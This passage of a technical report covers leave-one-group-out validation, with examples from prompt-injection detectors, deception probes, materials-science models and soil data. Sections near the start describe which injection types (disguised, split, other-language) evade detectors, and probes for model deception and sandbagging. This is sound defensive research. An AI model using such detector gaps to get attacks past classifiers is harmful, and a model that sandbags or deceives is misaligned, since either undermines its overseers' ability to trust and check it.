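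The stricter test still had some leakage. About 10.5% of the prompts had an exact copy in another dataset, and all of these were harmless prompts shared between harmless datasets. Holding out one dataset left the copies in the training data, so removing them would probably widen the gap.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features, then retrained it with each dataset removed. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier and wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight without dataset i, the retention of the feature is

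rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ / wⱼ over all datasets i.

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data and its lowest weight after removing any one dataset is 1.8, its retention is 0.9. If removing one dataset cuts the weight to 0.06, the retention is 0.03, and nearly all of the feature's apparent value came from that dataset. A negative retention means the weight changes sign, so evidence for an attack becomes evidence against one.

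Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising for Llama from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked useful in a simple check of which features correlate with attacks.

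Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, though. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects it will also lose its weight when that dataset is removed. When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcut features, the mean AUC on held-out mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features took their place. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the drop.

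A second experiment gives somewhat better evidence that the signals are entangled. Fomin removed from the activations the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. If the distinguishing directions had carried only information about the source, accuracy should have stayed the same or improved, so they seem to help identify the attack as well. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another.

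This may be why standard remedies failed. Fomin tried seven, including penalising a detector for recognising the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes and deleting shortcut features. They changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. None came close to closing the gap, though the tuning was limited and better versions might achieve more.

### New types of attack

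The drop can be larger when a whole type of attack is missing from the training data. When Fomin held out entire categories of prompts instead of single datasets, pooled AUC fell by a further 0.028. Detection of plainly harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, because the model could no longer train on one of the two datasets of such requests when it was tested on the other.

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built a set of 5,441 artificial prompts and trained a small language model to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. The model's accuracy was 100% on a random split and 75.5% on a test set that included three types of attack withheld from training (disguised text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages).

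The random split was unusually easy because 70% of its test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. The detector scored 75.5%, but calling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%, with a slightly higher F1.

This average combines very different results for different types of attack. In a repeat of the experiment, the detector caught every attack of a familiar type, even though the wording was new, and 88% of the split instructions, but only 18% of the disguised text. The overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many disguised prompts Akhi put in the test set. A published detector trained on other data caught all of the disguised prompts, so they were not inherently difficult.

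Adding just 24 examples of disguised and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test set of those two attack types and harmless prompts. But none of the harmless prompts in the training data were disguised or split, so the detector treated those forms as signs of an attack. The test set could not reveal this shortcut because its harmless prompts were not disguised or split either. When Akhi tested new kinds of disguise, the added examples raised the share of disguised malicious prompts that the detector caught from 23% to 96%, but reduced the share of disguised harmless ones that it let through from 92% to 9%.

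### Probes for deception

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe to detect deception from a language model's activations. They trained it on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but training on role-playing data had made the probe rely on the wrong part of them.

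Yoo and Skapars found a remedy that helped, whereas Fomin did not. They had a language model describe the main directions of variation in the role-playing data and judge which would apply to other datasets, without seeing those datasets. Restricting a probe to the 19 best-rated directions improved its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. They tried this on one language model with one training dataset, so it is unclear how widely it works.

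More varied training data may help too. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements had an AUC of only about 0.55 on lies that a model tells to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, but because its training data included every kind tested, this doesn't show that it would recognise a new kind of lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 28 varied families of falsehoods and found that they transferred well to new settings.

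## When does holding out a group cause little or no drop?

Scores tend to drop little when the training data contain rows much like those in the held-out group. A study of crystalline materials with over 700 held-out groups found high scores for most of them, and traced the failures to groups unlike anything in the training data. A small drop can mean that the model predicts well on data unlike its training data, or only that the held-out group resembled the training data. Measuring the distance between the held-out rows and the training rows helps distinguish these two cases.

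Small drops may also be more common than they are in published examples, because datasets with small drops make less interesting benchmarks. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on new groups, leaves out several candidate datasets because the drop was too small. In one, models had to recognise objects such as cars and traffic lights in driving images. Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 86.9% in new locations and rose from 87.1% to 89.7% at new times of day.

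### Over 700 tests on crystals

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues predicted formation energy, the energy absorbed or released when pure elements combine into a compound. Stable compounds have low values. The data came from three databases of quantum-mechanical calculations, with about 76,000, 146,000 and 1 million entries.

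Each held-out group contained all materials with a given chemical element, with any element from a given period or column of the periodic table, or with a given crystal symmetry. Unlike farms, these groups overlap. For example, iron oxide belongs to both the iron group and the oxygen group.

On the Materials Project, the middle-sized database, ALIGNN had an R² of 0.996 under a random split. ALIGNN is a graph neural network, which represents a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours. When each element was held out in turn, its R² was above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. XGBoost, which used a list of chemical and structural descriptors, had an R² of 0.979 under a random split and exceeded 0.95 for 68% of the held-out elements.

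New symmetries were easier still, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every held-out space group, the finest of the three symmetry classes in the study. It even scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the researchers held out the whole fourth, fifth or sixth period of the periodic table.

These drops look smaller in R² than they would in energy units. If the outcomes vary equally in both test sets, a fall from 0.996 to 0.95 means the root mean square error is about 3.5 times as large. That increase may matter to a chemist, even though 0.95 is a high R² for a crop or medical model.

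The main failures were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, R² was even negative.

### A new label does not make the data new

Many held-out groups were very similar to groups in the training data. A slight stretch turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, so a training set without cubic crystals still contains structures very similar to them. Elements can also be similar to each other. Li and colleagues made a small dataset of about 1,200 structures from only six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper. XGBoost had an R² of 0.87 to 0.93 with one metal held out, compared with 0.93 under a random split.

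Li and colleagues therefore distinguish two senses of out-of-distribution. A test set is *statistically* out-of-distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training data. Holding out an element always meets this condition, because all the test materials contain that element and none of the training materials do. A test set is *representationally* out-of-distribution if its rows lie outside the region that the training rows cover, either in the space of the model's inputs or in the space of the numbers into which a neural network converts them.

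To find this region, the researchers compressed the space to two dimensions and estimated the density of training rows around each test row. They counted a test row as covered if the density was above a cutoff. The training data covered 76% of the magnesium compounds in the smallest database, but only 13% of the oxygen compounds. When all materials with an element from the fifth period were held out, the training data covered 93% of them.

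A single group could contain compounds both inside and outside the covered region. Among oxygen compounds, R² was above 0.9 for those inside it and near zero for the rest. Even for magnesium, which the model predicted well overall, R² was much lower for the 24% of compounds outside the region.

Earlier work found that large models trained on simpler materials could accurately predict the properties of materials with five or more elements, and presented this as an emergent ability. Li and colleagues found that 92% of these more complex materials lay in the region covered by the training data. The model was filling gaps between known examples, which is useful but is little evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar chemistry.

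Test data can also resemble the training data even when it is newer. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) describes a benchmark for models that predict how a small molecule sits in a protein. All 2,600 test cases are newer than the models' training data, yet the results suggest that the models largely rely on memorised positions of similar molecules. Conversely, data can be out-of-distribution without a new group label. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for predicting molecular properties, holds out the molecules with the rarest property values.

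### More training can make the hard cases worse

More training data reduced the error when the test rows lay in the covered region, much as it does under a random split, but often increased the error for fluorine and hydrogen. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 1 million hydrogen-free compounds made ALIGNN's mean absolute error on hydrogen compounds about five times as large. The errors centred on zero with the small training set, but the model increasingly overestimated the energies as the training set grew, apparently because it had fitted the patterns of hydrogen-free compounds too closely.

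Longer training had a similar effect. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell during the first 20 rounds and then rose, while its error on a random test set kept falling. A developer who watched only the random test error would keep training and make the model worse on fluorine compounds.

In *MatFold*, Witman and Schindler (2024) found a milder version of this in two other datasets. More data helped models predict new compositions and new combinations of elements. But on new elements, the error levelled off in one dataset and did not improve in the other.

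The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. In *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, Zhao and Li (2026) left an element out of the training data, then added a few compounds that contained it. (Li also led the 2024 study.) They tested platinum, iodine, boron, hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine. When they held out fluorine, they also held out chlorine and bromine. Adding two compounds cut the error for hydrogen and fluorine by more than 75%. With ten, the mean absolute error was below 0.2 electronvolts (eV) per atom for all six elements.

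### Why a good ranking can have a poor R²

ALIGNN still put the oxygen and hydrogen compounds in roughly the right order, but nearly all its predicted energies were too high. Its predictions had a correlation with the true energies of 0.9 for oxygen compounds and 0.7 for hydrogen compounds. Predicting values that are all too high by a similar amount lowers R² but not correlation, as with the three fields whose predicted yields were all 2 tons too high.

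If r is the correlation, the best possible straight-line correction of the predictions gives

R² after correction = r².

That is 0.81 for oxygen and 0.49 for hydrogen. The uncorrected predictions can still help to choose the most stable of several hydrogen compounds. They are misleading in a search that mixes hydrogen compounds with others, because the hydrogen compounds will all look less stable than they are.

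Finding the right correction requires some known outcomes from the new group, and retraining the model on those outcomes can reduce the error more. Zhao and Li compared the two methods with ten compounds. For hydrogen, a straight-line correction reduced the mean absolute error from 1.62 to 0.59 eV per atom, but adding the same ten compounds to the training data and retraining reduced it to 0.14. For fluorine, the error fell from 1.50 to 0.63 with the correction and to 0.13 with retraining. The larger reductions from retraining show that the model's errors were more than a simple shift.

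### The inputs decide what is familiar

Other studies confirm that hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen are difficult, but they also show that the other elements are easy only for some models. Many neural networks give each element its own list of numbers and adjust it during training. If an element never appears in the training data, its list stays at its random starting values. *Beyond training data* (Mahdavi, Honavar and Morgan, 2025) tested one such network, MACE, by holding out eight or nine elements at a time. Its mean absolute error was about 0.02 eV per atom when the training data included those elements. When they were held out, the error was 0.37 to 0.43 eV per atom even at the best point in training.

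They then described each element by 58 known properties, such as its size and melting point. The error on the held-out elements fell sharply, to between 0.07 and 0.11 eV per atom, but was still three to six times that of the model trained on those elements.

Zhao and Li found that a model can do worse with a poor description of each element than with none. They held out oxygen and tested ALIGNN on the same compounds with three different inputs. The error was 2.83 eV per atom when each element had an arbitrary label, 0.92 when all elements had the same input, and 0.75 when the input was a set of chemical properties sorted into bins. Whether a group is unfamiliar therefore depends on the model's inputs as well as on the group.

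The same reasoning may explain why new crystal symmetries are sometimes hard for a model. Witman and Schindler studied a random forest that predicts work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a surface. Its inputs described the elements in detail but contained little about the crystal structure. Its mean error was 59% higher than with a random split when they held out elements, and 133% higher when they held out space groups, which classify crystals by symmetry. New elements were harder than new space groups for a graph neural network that took the whole crystal structure as input and predicted a different property.

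The mean can hide this unevenness. In a third dataset, on how strongly materials resist compression, Witman and Schindler found that holding out an element clearly raised the mean error because a few elements were predicted very poorly. The median error was comparable to that for new structures.

### Measuring the distance to the training data

*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) develops a distance score that needs only the inputs of a new row.

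1. Rescale every input so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data.
2. Place a small hump of fixed width over each training row and add the humps together. The total height at any point is the density there.
3. Divide the density at the new row by the highest density at any training row, and subtract the result from 1.

The score is 0 where training rows are most crowded and 1 where there are none nearby. Suppose there is one input, with training rows at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the hump around each row has height 1 − u² at distance u and ends at a distance of 1. The density is the sum of the humps, and it is highest at 0.5, where it is 0.75 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.5. Only the hump around 1 reaches a new row at 1.5, and its height there is 0.75, so the new row's score is 1 − 0.75/2.5 = 0.7. No hump reaches a new row at 3, so its score is 1.

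The density of training rows around a new row is a better guide than whether that row falls within the outer limits of the training data. If the training rows form a ring, a row in the middle is within those limits but has no training rows near it.

Schultz and colleagues tested the score on four materials datasets and one artificial one, with four types of model. Average error generally rose with distance. Errors for single rows were much noisier, because a prediction for an unfamiliar row can be right by luck. The score can also fail when there are very many inputs.

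For leave-one-group-out validation, it is natural to compare the held-out rows' distances from the training data with those of test rows from a random split. If the held-out rows are no further away, a small drop shows only that the model works on groups similar to those it was trained on. That may be enough for a developer if future groups will be just as similar. If the held-out rows are much further away and the errors stay low even for the most distant ones, that is good evidence that the model generalises. On the German dairy farms, mastitis models did about as well on new farms as on old ones, but the scores alone don't show whether the models generalise or the new farms were similar to the old ones.

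Xiao and Tadano (2026), in *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, made a comparison of this kind on the same three databases as Li and colleagues. They divided the distance between held-out and training compounds by the distance between two random samples of training compounds, so a value of 1 means no unusual distance. They also avoided compressing the data to two dimensions, which can distort distances. Compounds with a small share of the held-out element were close to the training data, and most models predicted them nearly as well as under a random split. As the share rose, distance increased and R² generally fell. (Mahdavi and colleagues saw no such trend in absolute error.)

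Xiao and Tadano also tested directly whether a held-out element is easy to predict because the training data include related elements. For each held-out element, they ranked the other elements by how similarly they behave to it in a pretrained network's representation of compounds, and removed all compounds of the six most related elements while keeping the training set at 10,000 compounds. In the largest database, this raised the error by 0.10 to 0.11 eV per atom, while removing six less related elements changed it by less than 0.005 eV per atom. The pretrained network had probably seen the held-out elements before, so this was not a test on entirely new chemistry, but it is strong evidence that related examples matter more than the number of examples.

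Distance is an imperfect predictor of error. Across elements, the correlation between error and similarity to the six most related elements ranged from −0.29 to −0.74, depending on the model, the property and the database. When Xiao and Tadano measured similarity by standard chemical properties, oxygen and fluorine were fairly similar to other elements, yet the models predicted their compounds poorly. Distance between inputs also can't be used to detect when the same inputs go with different outcomes in the new group. For example, the same gait in a cow can mean something different on soft ground.

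The held-out group also has to differ from the training data in a way that matters for the task. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined a model that predicts how strongly small molecules bind to proteins. The correlation between its predictions and the measurements was about 0.1 for unfamiliar protein families and about 0.5 for the most familiar ones. Similarity to the small molecules in the training data made no such difference, so a test that held out only unfamiliar molecules would have missed the model's main weakness.

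## Why are scores unstable when groups are few, small or unequal?

A leave-one-group-out score is an average over groups, so its precision depends mainly on the number of groups. Adding rows to the same groups soon stops improving precision. Small groups give noisy scores, and one very large group can largely determine the result. The result also depends on how the researcher combines the groups. In one small example below, the same predictions have an AUC of 0.5 within every group and 0.23 when pooled.

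### Many rows from few groups

Suppose a lameness model is more accurate on some farms than on others, and let τ be the standard deviation of its true accuracy across all farms. A researcher who tests m cows on a farm doesn't observe the true accuracy exactly. The measured accuracy also contains chance error with a variance of σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single cow's result (1 if the prediction is correct, 0 if not) around the farm's true accuracy. The two variances add up, and averaging over G independent farms divides the sum by G:

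variance of the mean score ≈ (τ² + σ²/m) / G.

More cows per farm reduce only the second term, while more farms reduce both.

If the average accuracy is 0.8 and τ is 0.10, roughly two thirds of farms have a true accuracy between 0.7 and 0.9. The total variance of a single result is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Differences between farms account for τ² = 0.01 of this, which leaves σ² = 0.15. In the table, 5,000 cows are spread over different numbers of farms.

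| Farms | Cows per farm | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.045 | ±0.125 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.032 | ±0.073 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.023 | ±0.048 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.015 | ±0.030 |
| 200 | 25 | 0.009 | ±0.018 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.006 | ±0.011 |

The last row also gives the margin that a researcher would calculate by treating all 5,000 cows as independent. With five farms, that margin would be 11 times too narrow, mostly because the standard error would be too small. The researcher also has to estimate the standard error from only five scores, which widens the margin from the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side to 2.78. Testing a million cows on the same five farms would only narrow the margin from ±0.125 to ±0.124.

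Baygin and colleagues express the same problem as an effective sample size. If ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group, N rows in groups of m are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent rows. On the five farms, ρ is 0.01/0.16, or about 0.06. That looks negligible, but it makes the 5,000 cows worth only 79 independent ones, and no number of cows from five farms could be worth more than 80. In an example that Baygin and colleagues give, 600 EEG segments from 30 people, with a correlation of 0.60, are worth about 48. Shulman's interval for the eight drone recordings was too narrow for the same reason.

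In practice τ is unknown, and a few groups give a poor estimate of it. The first four-farm example had scores of 90%, 88%, 86% and 56%. Their standard deviation is 16 points, so the standard error of the mean is 8 points and the 95% interval runs from 54% to 106%, although no score can exceed 100%. Baygin and colleagues have the same problem in a constructed example with three hospitals, where accuracy is 89%, 80% and 61%, and they give the observed range instead of an interval.

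An interval calculated from only a few groups can also be far too narrow. If farm D had not taken part and the other scores had stayed the same, the researcher would have reported 88% plus or minus 5 points, with no sign that a farm like D was possible.

### Why there is no unbiased estimate of the variance

The formula wrongly treats the farms' scores as independent. With five farms, any two models share three of their four training farms, and each test farm is also training data for the other four models. One unusual farm can therefore affect all five scores.

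Geras and Sutton account for this by splitting the variance of the leave-one-group-out estimate into parts. Let γ be the covariance between the errors on two rows from different groups. If all groups have the same size and are random draws from one population, their decomposition becomes

variance = (τ² + σ²/m) / G + γ(G − 1) / G.

Geras and Sutton write that in practice γ is almost always positive unless the groups are small. The simple formula therefore tends to understate the uncertainty, even if the researcher knows τ.

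In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no method of estimating γ from the results and adding it to the variance is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data. Geras and Sutton extended the proof to whole groups with different average errors.

The core of the argument is short. Let μ be the expected error, v the variance of a single error, and ω the covariance between two errors in the same group. An estimator of the variance has to work with products of errors. The expected product is v + μ² for an error multiplied by itself, ω + μ² for two errors in the same group and γ + μ² for two errors in different groups. The variance of the mean error is

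v × 1/(Gm) + ω × (m − 1)/(Gm) + γ × (G − 1)/G.

To get this from the products, the estimator has to give them the same three weights. Those weights add up to 1, so the result also includes μ² with a coefficient of 1. The weights would have to add up to 0 for μ² to cancel, and no set of weights can satisfy both conditions.

Bengio and Grandvalet also give a more intuitive reason. A round of cross-validation produces only one average error, and you can't estimate a variance from one value. Splitting the same data again does not produce an independent second value.

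The usual estimate, the variance among the G group scores divided by G, falls short of the true variance by exactly γ under the same assumptions. How much this matters depends on the model and the data. In simulations with independent rows, Bengio and Grandvalet found that the error from ignoring such covariances can be as large as the variance itself. In *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) describe an example in which the estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the confidence interval was too narrow by a factor of about 1.6.

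One partial remedy, from Bates and colleagues, is a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the error of the cross-validation score over many subsamples. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) proposes estimators that become accurate as the dataset grows, provided the learning method is stable. These estimators can still be biased in any finite dataset, so the result is consistent with the proof. For leave-one-group-out validation, the number of groups presumably has to grow, so the estimators may still be inaccurate with only five farms.

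Geras and Sutton designed an estimator for grouped data that doubles the average variance of the errors within groups and divides it by the number of rows. It had negligible bias when they tested it on Amazon reviews with many reviews per category, but they drew new reviews from the same ten product categories each time, so the test measured how much the score would change with other reviews from those categories. For the five farms, their estimator would give a margin of about ±0.015 rather than ±0.125, because it leaves out the variation due to which farms took part. They reject the variance among group scores because it does not shrink to zero as rows are added, but an estimate for predictions on new farms should behave that way.

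### Repeating the test does not help

Researchers often repeat random k-fold cross-validation with new folds and average the results. According to *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026), this reduces only the noise from randomly dividing the rows into folds, not the noise from which rows happened to be collected. Leave-one-row-out and leave-one-group-out validation have no noise from the division, because they test on every row or every group in turn. Repeating leave-one-group-out validation therefore gives the same score, apart from any randomness in training, even if the true margin of error is wide.

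In theory, leave-one-row-out validation generally has the lowest variance of all k-fold designs when rows are independent and learning conditions are conventional, although textbooks often describe it as the most variable. Baygin and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 80 rows and found an exception in unpruned decision trees, which can change a lot when a single row is removed. The standard deviation of the trees' accuracy was 8.8 points with one row left out and 7.5 points with ten folds. For a stable linear method, it was 5.5 points with one row left out and 6.0 points with ten folds. If groups behave like rows in this respect, putting several groups in each fold would make the score steadier only for unstable models.

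### Small groups

A mean over many small groups can be precise, as the row for 200 farms in the table shows, but the individual group scores are not. With 25 rows and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a group's score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08.

Even if a model is equally accurate on every farm, scores of 70% and 90% will be common. Among 40 such farms, there is about an even chance that at least one scores 60% or less. A researcher who tries to explain the worst farm's score may therefore be trying to explain chance variation. If true accuracy does vary between farms, with a τ of 0.10 as before, chance still accounts for more than a third of the variance among the scores of 25-cow farms.

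Small groups also often have no AUC, because all their rows belong to one class. If 10% of all cows are lame and each cow's lameness is independent of the others', about 7% of farms with 25 cows will have no lame cow. If 2% are lame, about 60% of such farms will have none. The farms without an AUC are mostly those where lameness is rare, so an average over the remaining farms doesn't describe farms in general. Even when AUC can be calculated, it can depend on very few cases. On a farm with two lame cows, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers AUC by 0.5.

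F1 is defined more often, but it changes with the share of positive cases. Suppose a model detects 80% of lame cows and raises false alarms on 10% of sound ones. Its F1 is 0.59 on a farm where 10% of cows are lame and 0.73 where 20% are, although the model works equally well on both. *Beyond the Fold* examined the effect of dividing people into three folds to test software that recognises facial movements. For two of the movements, the share of positive images differed by more than 10 percentage points between folds, so F1 would vary from fold to fold even with identical training conditions.

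### One large group

Suppose there are five farms with 900, 25, 25, 25 and 25 cows. A pooled accuracy gives every cow the same weight, so the largest farm makes up 90% of the score. The number of equal groups that would average out the differences between farms equally well is

effective number of groups = (sum of the group sizes)² / (sum of the squared group sizes).

When groups are equal in size, the effective number of groups equals the actual number. Here it is 1,000² / 812,500, or about 1.2, so the pooled score is barely more informative about new farms than a test on the largest farm alone.

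With the same τ and σ² as before, the standard error of the pooled accuracy is 0.091. Giving each farm the same weight lowers it to 0.054, even though four of the five scores are each based on only 25 cows. Treating all 1,000 cows as independent would give 0.013.

Holding out the largest farm also removes most of the training data. The model then has only 100 cows to learn from, compared with 975 when any other farm is held out. Nine tenths of the predictions in the pooled score therefore come from a model trained on a tenth of the data, so the score probably underestimates how well a final model trained on all 1,000 cows would perform.

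The choice of weights also determines what the score estimates, as Baygin and colleagues explain. A pooled score estimates performance on a random row, so large groups count for more, while an average of group scores estimates performance on a random group, which is closer to what a farmer wants to know before buying the system. In their example, two folds of 10 and 90 rows have accuracies of 90% and 80%, which gives an average of 85% and a pooled accuracy of 81%. For F1, the average is 73.3% and the pooled value is 79.6%. Both methods are valid, but switching between them can change the score more than replacing one model with another.

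### The same predictions, two values of R²

For R², the choice matters even when all groups are the same size. In the earlier example with ten groups, a model that could only predict the mean of the other nine had an expected squared error of 5.44, which gave an R² of −0.09 against the total variance of 5. Within a single held-out group, however, the outcomes vary around their own mean with a variance of only 1. Measured against that, R² averages

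1 − 5.44/1 = −4.44.

The predictions are the same in both cases, but in the second the model competes with the held-out group's own mean.

Per-group R² also varies widely. If the group effects are normally distributed and the groups are large, half of the groups will have an R² above −2.0, but one in twenty will have an R² below −17. One unusual group can therefore dominate the average R² of ten groups.

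### A soil database with 162 groups

One real dataset has nearly all of these problems. Before building a road or an embankment, engineers need to know how densely its soil can be packed and at what water content it packs best. The standard laboratory test takes about a working day per soil. *A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines* (Youwai, Phutthananon and Kongkitkul, 2026) collects 2,854 test results from six public sources and trains models to predict both quantities from routine soil measurements and the amount of compaction effort.

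The records are divided into 162 groups, such as a US state, a site or an original publication. Of these, 94 contain a single record, while the largest contains 269. One source, a US programme that monitors road pavements, supplies 69% of the records and is divided by state into 54 groups. When weighted by size, the 162 groups count as at most 46 and the six sources as only two, based on the published totals for each source.

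If every record has the same weight, the American road programme dominates the score. Giving each group the same weight instead makes a small source dominate, because it has more than half of the groups (83 of 162) but only 6% of the records.

TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, was the most accurate model under random folds. For maximum density, its pooled R² was 0.824 with random folds, 0.727 with five folds made up of whole groups and 0.520 with one source held out at a time. The next table breaks down the 0.520 by source. Densities are in tonnes per cubic metre, and each R² compares the model's predictions with always predicting the held-out source's mean.

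| Records held out | Records for training | Standard deviation of density | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,976 | 878 | 0.210 | 0.121 | 0.436 |
| 395 | 2,459 | 0.181 | 0.103 | 0.500 |
| 269 | 2,585 | 0.223 | 0.105 | 0.664 |
| 169 | 2,685 | 0.173 | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| 38 | 2,816 | 0.096 | 0.060 | 0.196 |
| 7 | 2,847 | 0.159 | 0.159 | −0.443 |

The source with 38 records has by far the smallest error but the second-lowest R². Its soils all have similar densities, so their mean is a good prediction that is hard to improve on. For the source with seven records, the model did worse than the mean, and Youwai and colleagues advise against drawing any conclusion from it. Five of the six values are below the pooled R² of 0.520, partly because predicting differences between sources also raises the pooled R².

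In the first row, one source dominates the pooled score. Holding out the American records leaves 878 records for training, and predictions from that one model make up 69% of the score. For water content, TabPFN had a pooled R² of 0.614 with sources held out, against 0.225 for XGBoost. Judging from the figures for individual sources, about 89% of the difference in squared error comes from the American records, so this comparison depends mostly on one of the six tests. Youwai and colleagues attribute the gap between the models to how missing values were coded, not to the type of model.

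A group can also be irreplaceable because it contains a kind of data that no other group has. All 101 tests with a non-standard compaction effort come from the source with 169 records. When that source is held out, the model trains only on tests with the standard effort. XGBoost's R² for density was −0.490 on this source, the worst result for any source.

Youwai and colleagues also ran XGBoost with each of the 162 groups held out in turn. For density, the median group had a mean absolute error of 0.066. A tenth of the groups had errors above 0.110, and the worst reached 0.268. Youwai and colleagues conclude that a pooled error understates the risk of a large error on an individual material. That is reasonable, but more than half of the group errors are each based on a single test, so the long tail must be partly due to chance.

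The median can mislead in the other direction. Averaged over records, XGBoost's mean absolute error rose from 0.068 with random folds to 0.088 when whole groups were held out. The median group error was 0.066, which suggests no loss of accuracy. The median does not show the increase because it gives a group with one record as much weight as a group with 269, and because it ignores the size of the errors in the worst groups.

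### When holding out a group shifts the class balance

Pooling can also push a score below chance, through the bias that Austin and colleagues found in leave-one-row-out validation. Suppose five of ten cows are lame, and a model ignores its inputs and predicts the share of lame cows in the training data. It predicts 0.44 when a lame cow is held out, because four of the remaining nine are lame, and 0.56 when a sound cow is held out, because five of the remaining nine are lame. Every lame cow gets a lower score than every sound cow, so the pooled AUC is 0, whereas chance would give 0.5. A model that predicts the negative of the training share would have a perfect AUC of 1.

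Real models fall somewhere in between, depending on how strongly their predictions are drawn towards the training average. Regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, draws predictions towards that average. On random data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0 with strong regularisation and 0.48 with the weakest setting. A researcher who uses these scores to choose the regularisation strength will therefore tend to set it too low. When Austin and colleagues predicted the side effects of a cancer treatment, ordinary leave-one-row-out validation favoured weak regularisation, with an AUC of 0.817. After they corrected the bias, stronger regularisation was best, with an AUC of 0.845.

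Their correction removes one additional training row of the opposite class in each round, so the class balance is always the same. On 49 public datasets cut down to 50 rows each, it raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four published medical analyses, the gain was 0.005 to 0.021.

Holding out more randomly chosen rows together weakens the bias, because their class balance is then closer to that of the whole dataset. Holding out a whole group may not have this effect, because the share of positive cases can vary widely between groups. In an example made up for this report, three farms have the same number of cows, and 20% are lame on the first farm, 50% on the second and 80% on the third. The model again predicts the share of lame cows in its training data.

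| Held-out farm | Lame cows | Prediction for every cow | AUC within the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| B | 50% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C | 80% | 0.35 | 0.5 |

All cows on the same farm get the same score, so every comparison within a farm is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. In the pooled data, the farm with the most lame cows has the lowest score. The lame cow scores higher in 10.7% of all pairs of a lame and a sound cow, and the two tie in 25.3%. Ties count half, so the pooled AUC is 0.107 + 0.253/2, or 0.23.

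The same three farms can produce a very large drop in AUC. Suppose the inputs reveal only which farm a cow is on. Under a random split, a model that ranks cows by their farm's rate of lameness gets a pooled AUC of 0.77. When farms are held out, the AUC is 0.23 if the model predicts the training average for an unfamiliar farm. The drop is 0.53 before rounding, yet in both tests the model is no better than chance at telling lame cows from sound ones on the same farm.

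*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) measured this bias in models that classify people by their eye movements. The researchers shuffled the labels, so a fair AUC would average 0.5. In the task of telling native from non-native readers, pooled AUC averaged 0.41 when the folds differed in their share of native readers, and 0.48 to 0.49 when the classes were balanced across folds. AUC calculated within each balanced fold averaged 0.49 to 0.51. With the real labels and balanced folds, pooled and within-fold AUC usually differed by about 0.002, and never by more than 0.051. Balancing the folds therefore removed most of the bias in this study.

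Balancing is impossible if each group is one person with one diagnosis, because every held-out group then contains a single class. That leaves only the pooled AUC, which has the full bias. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes a method for single rows that avoids this bias by holding out one positive and one negative case together and comparing only those two predictions. Both predictions come from the same model, so a shift in the training average affects them equally. The same could be done with people by holding out one patient and one healthy person at a time. With 15 of each, this would take 225 fits instead of 30, and the result would still be based on 30 people.

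## When is leave-one-group-out the wrong test?

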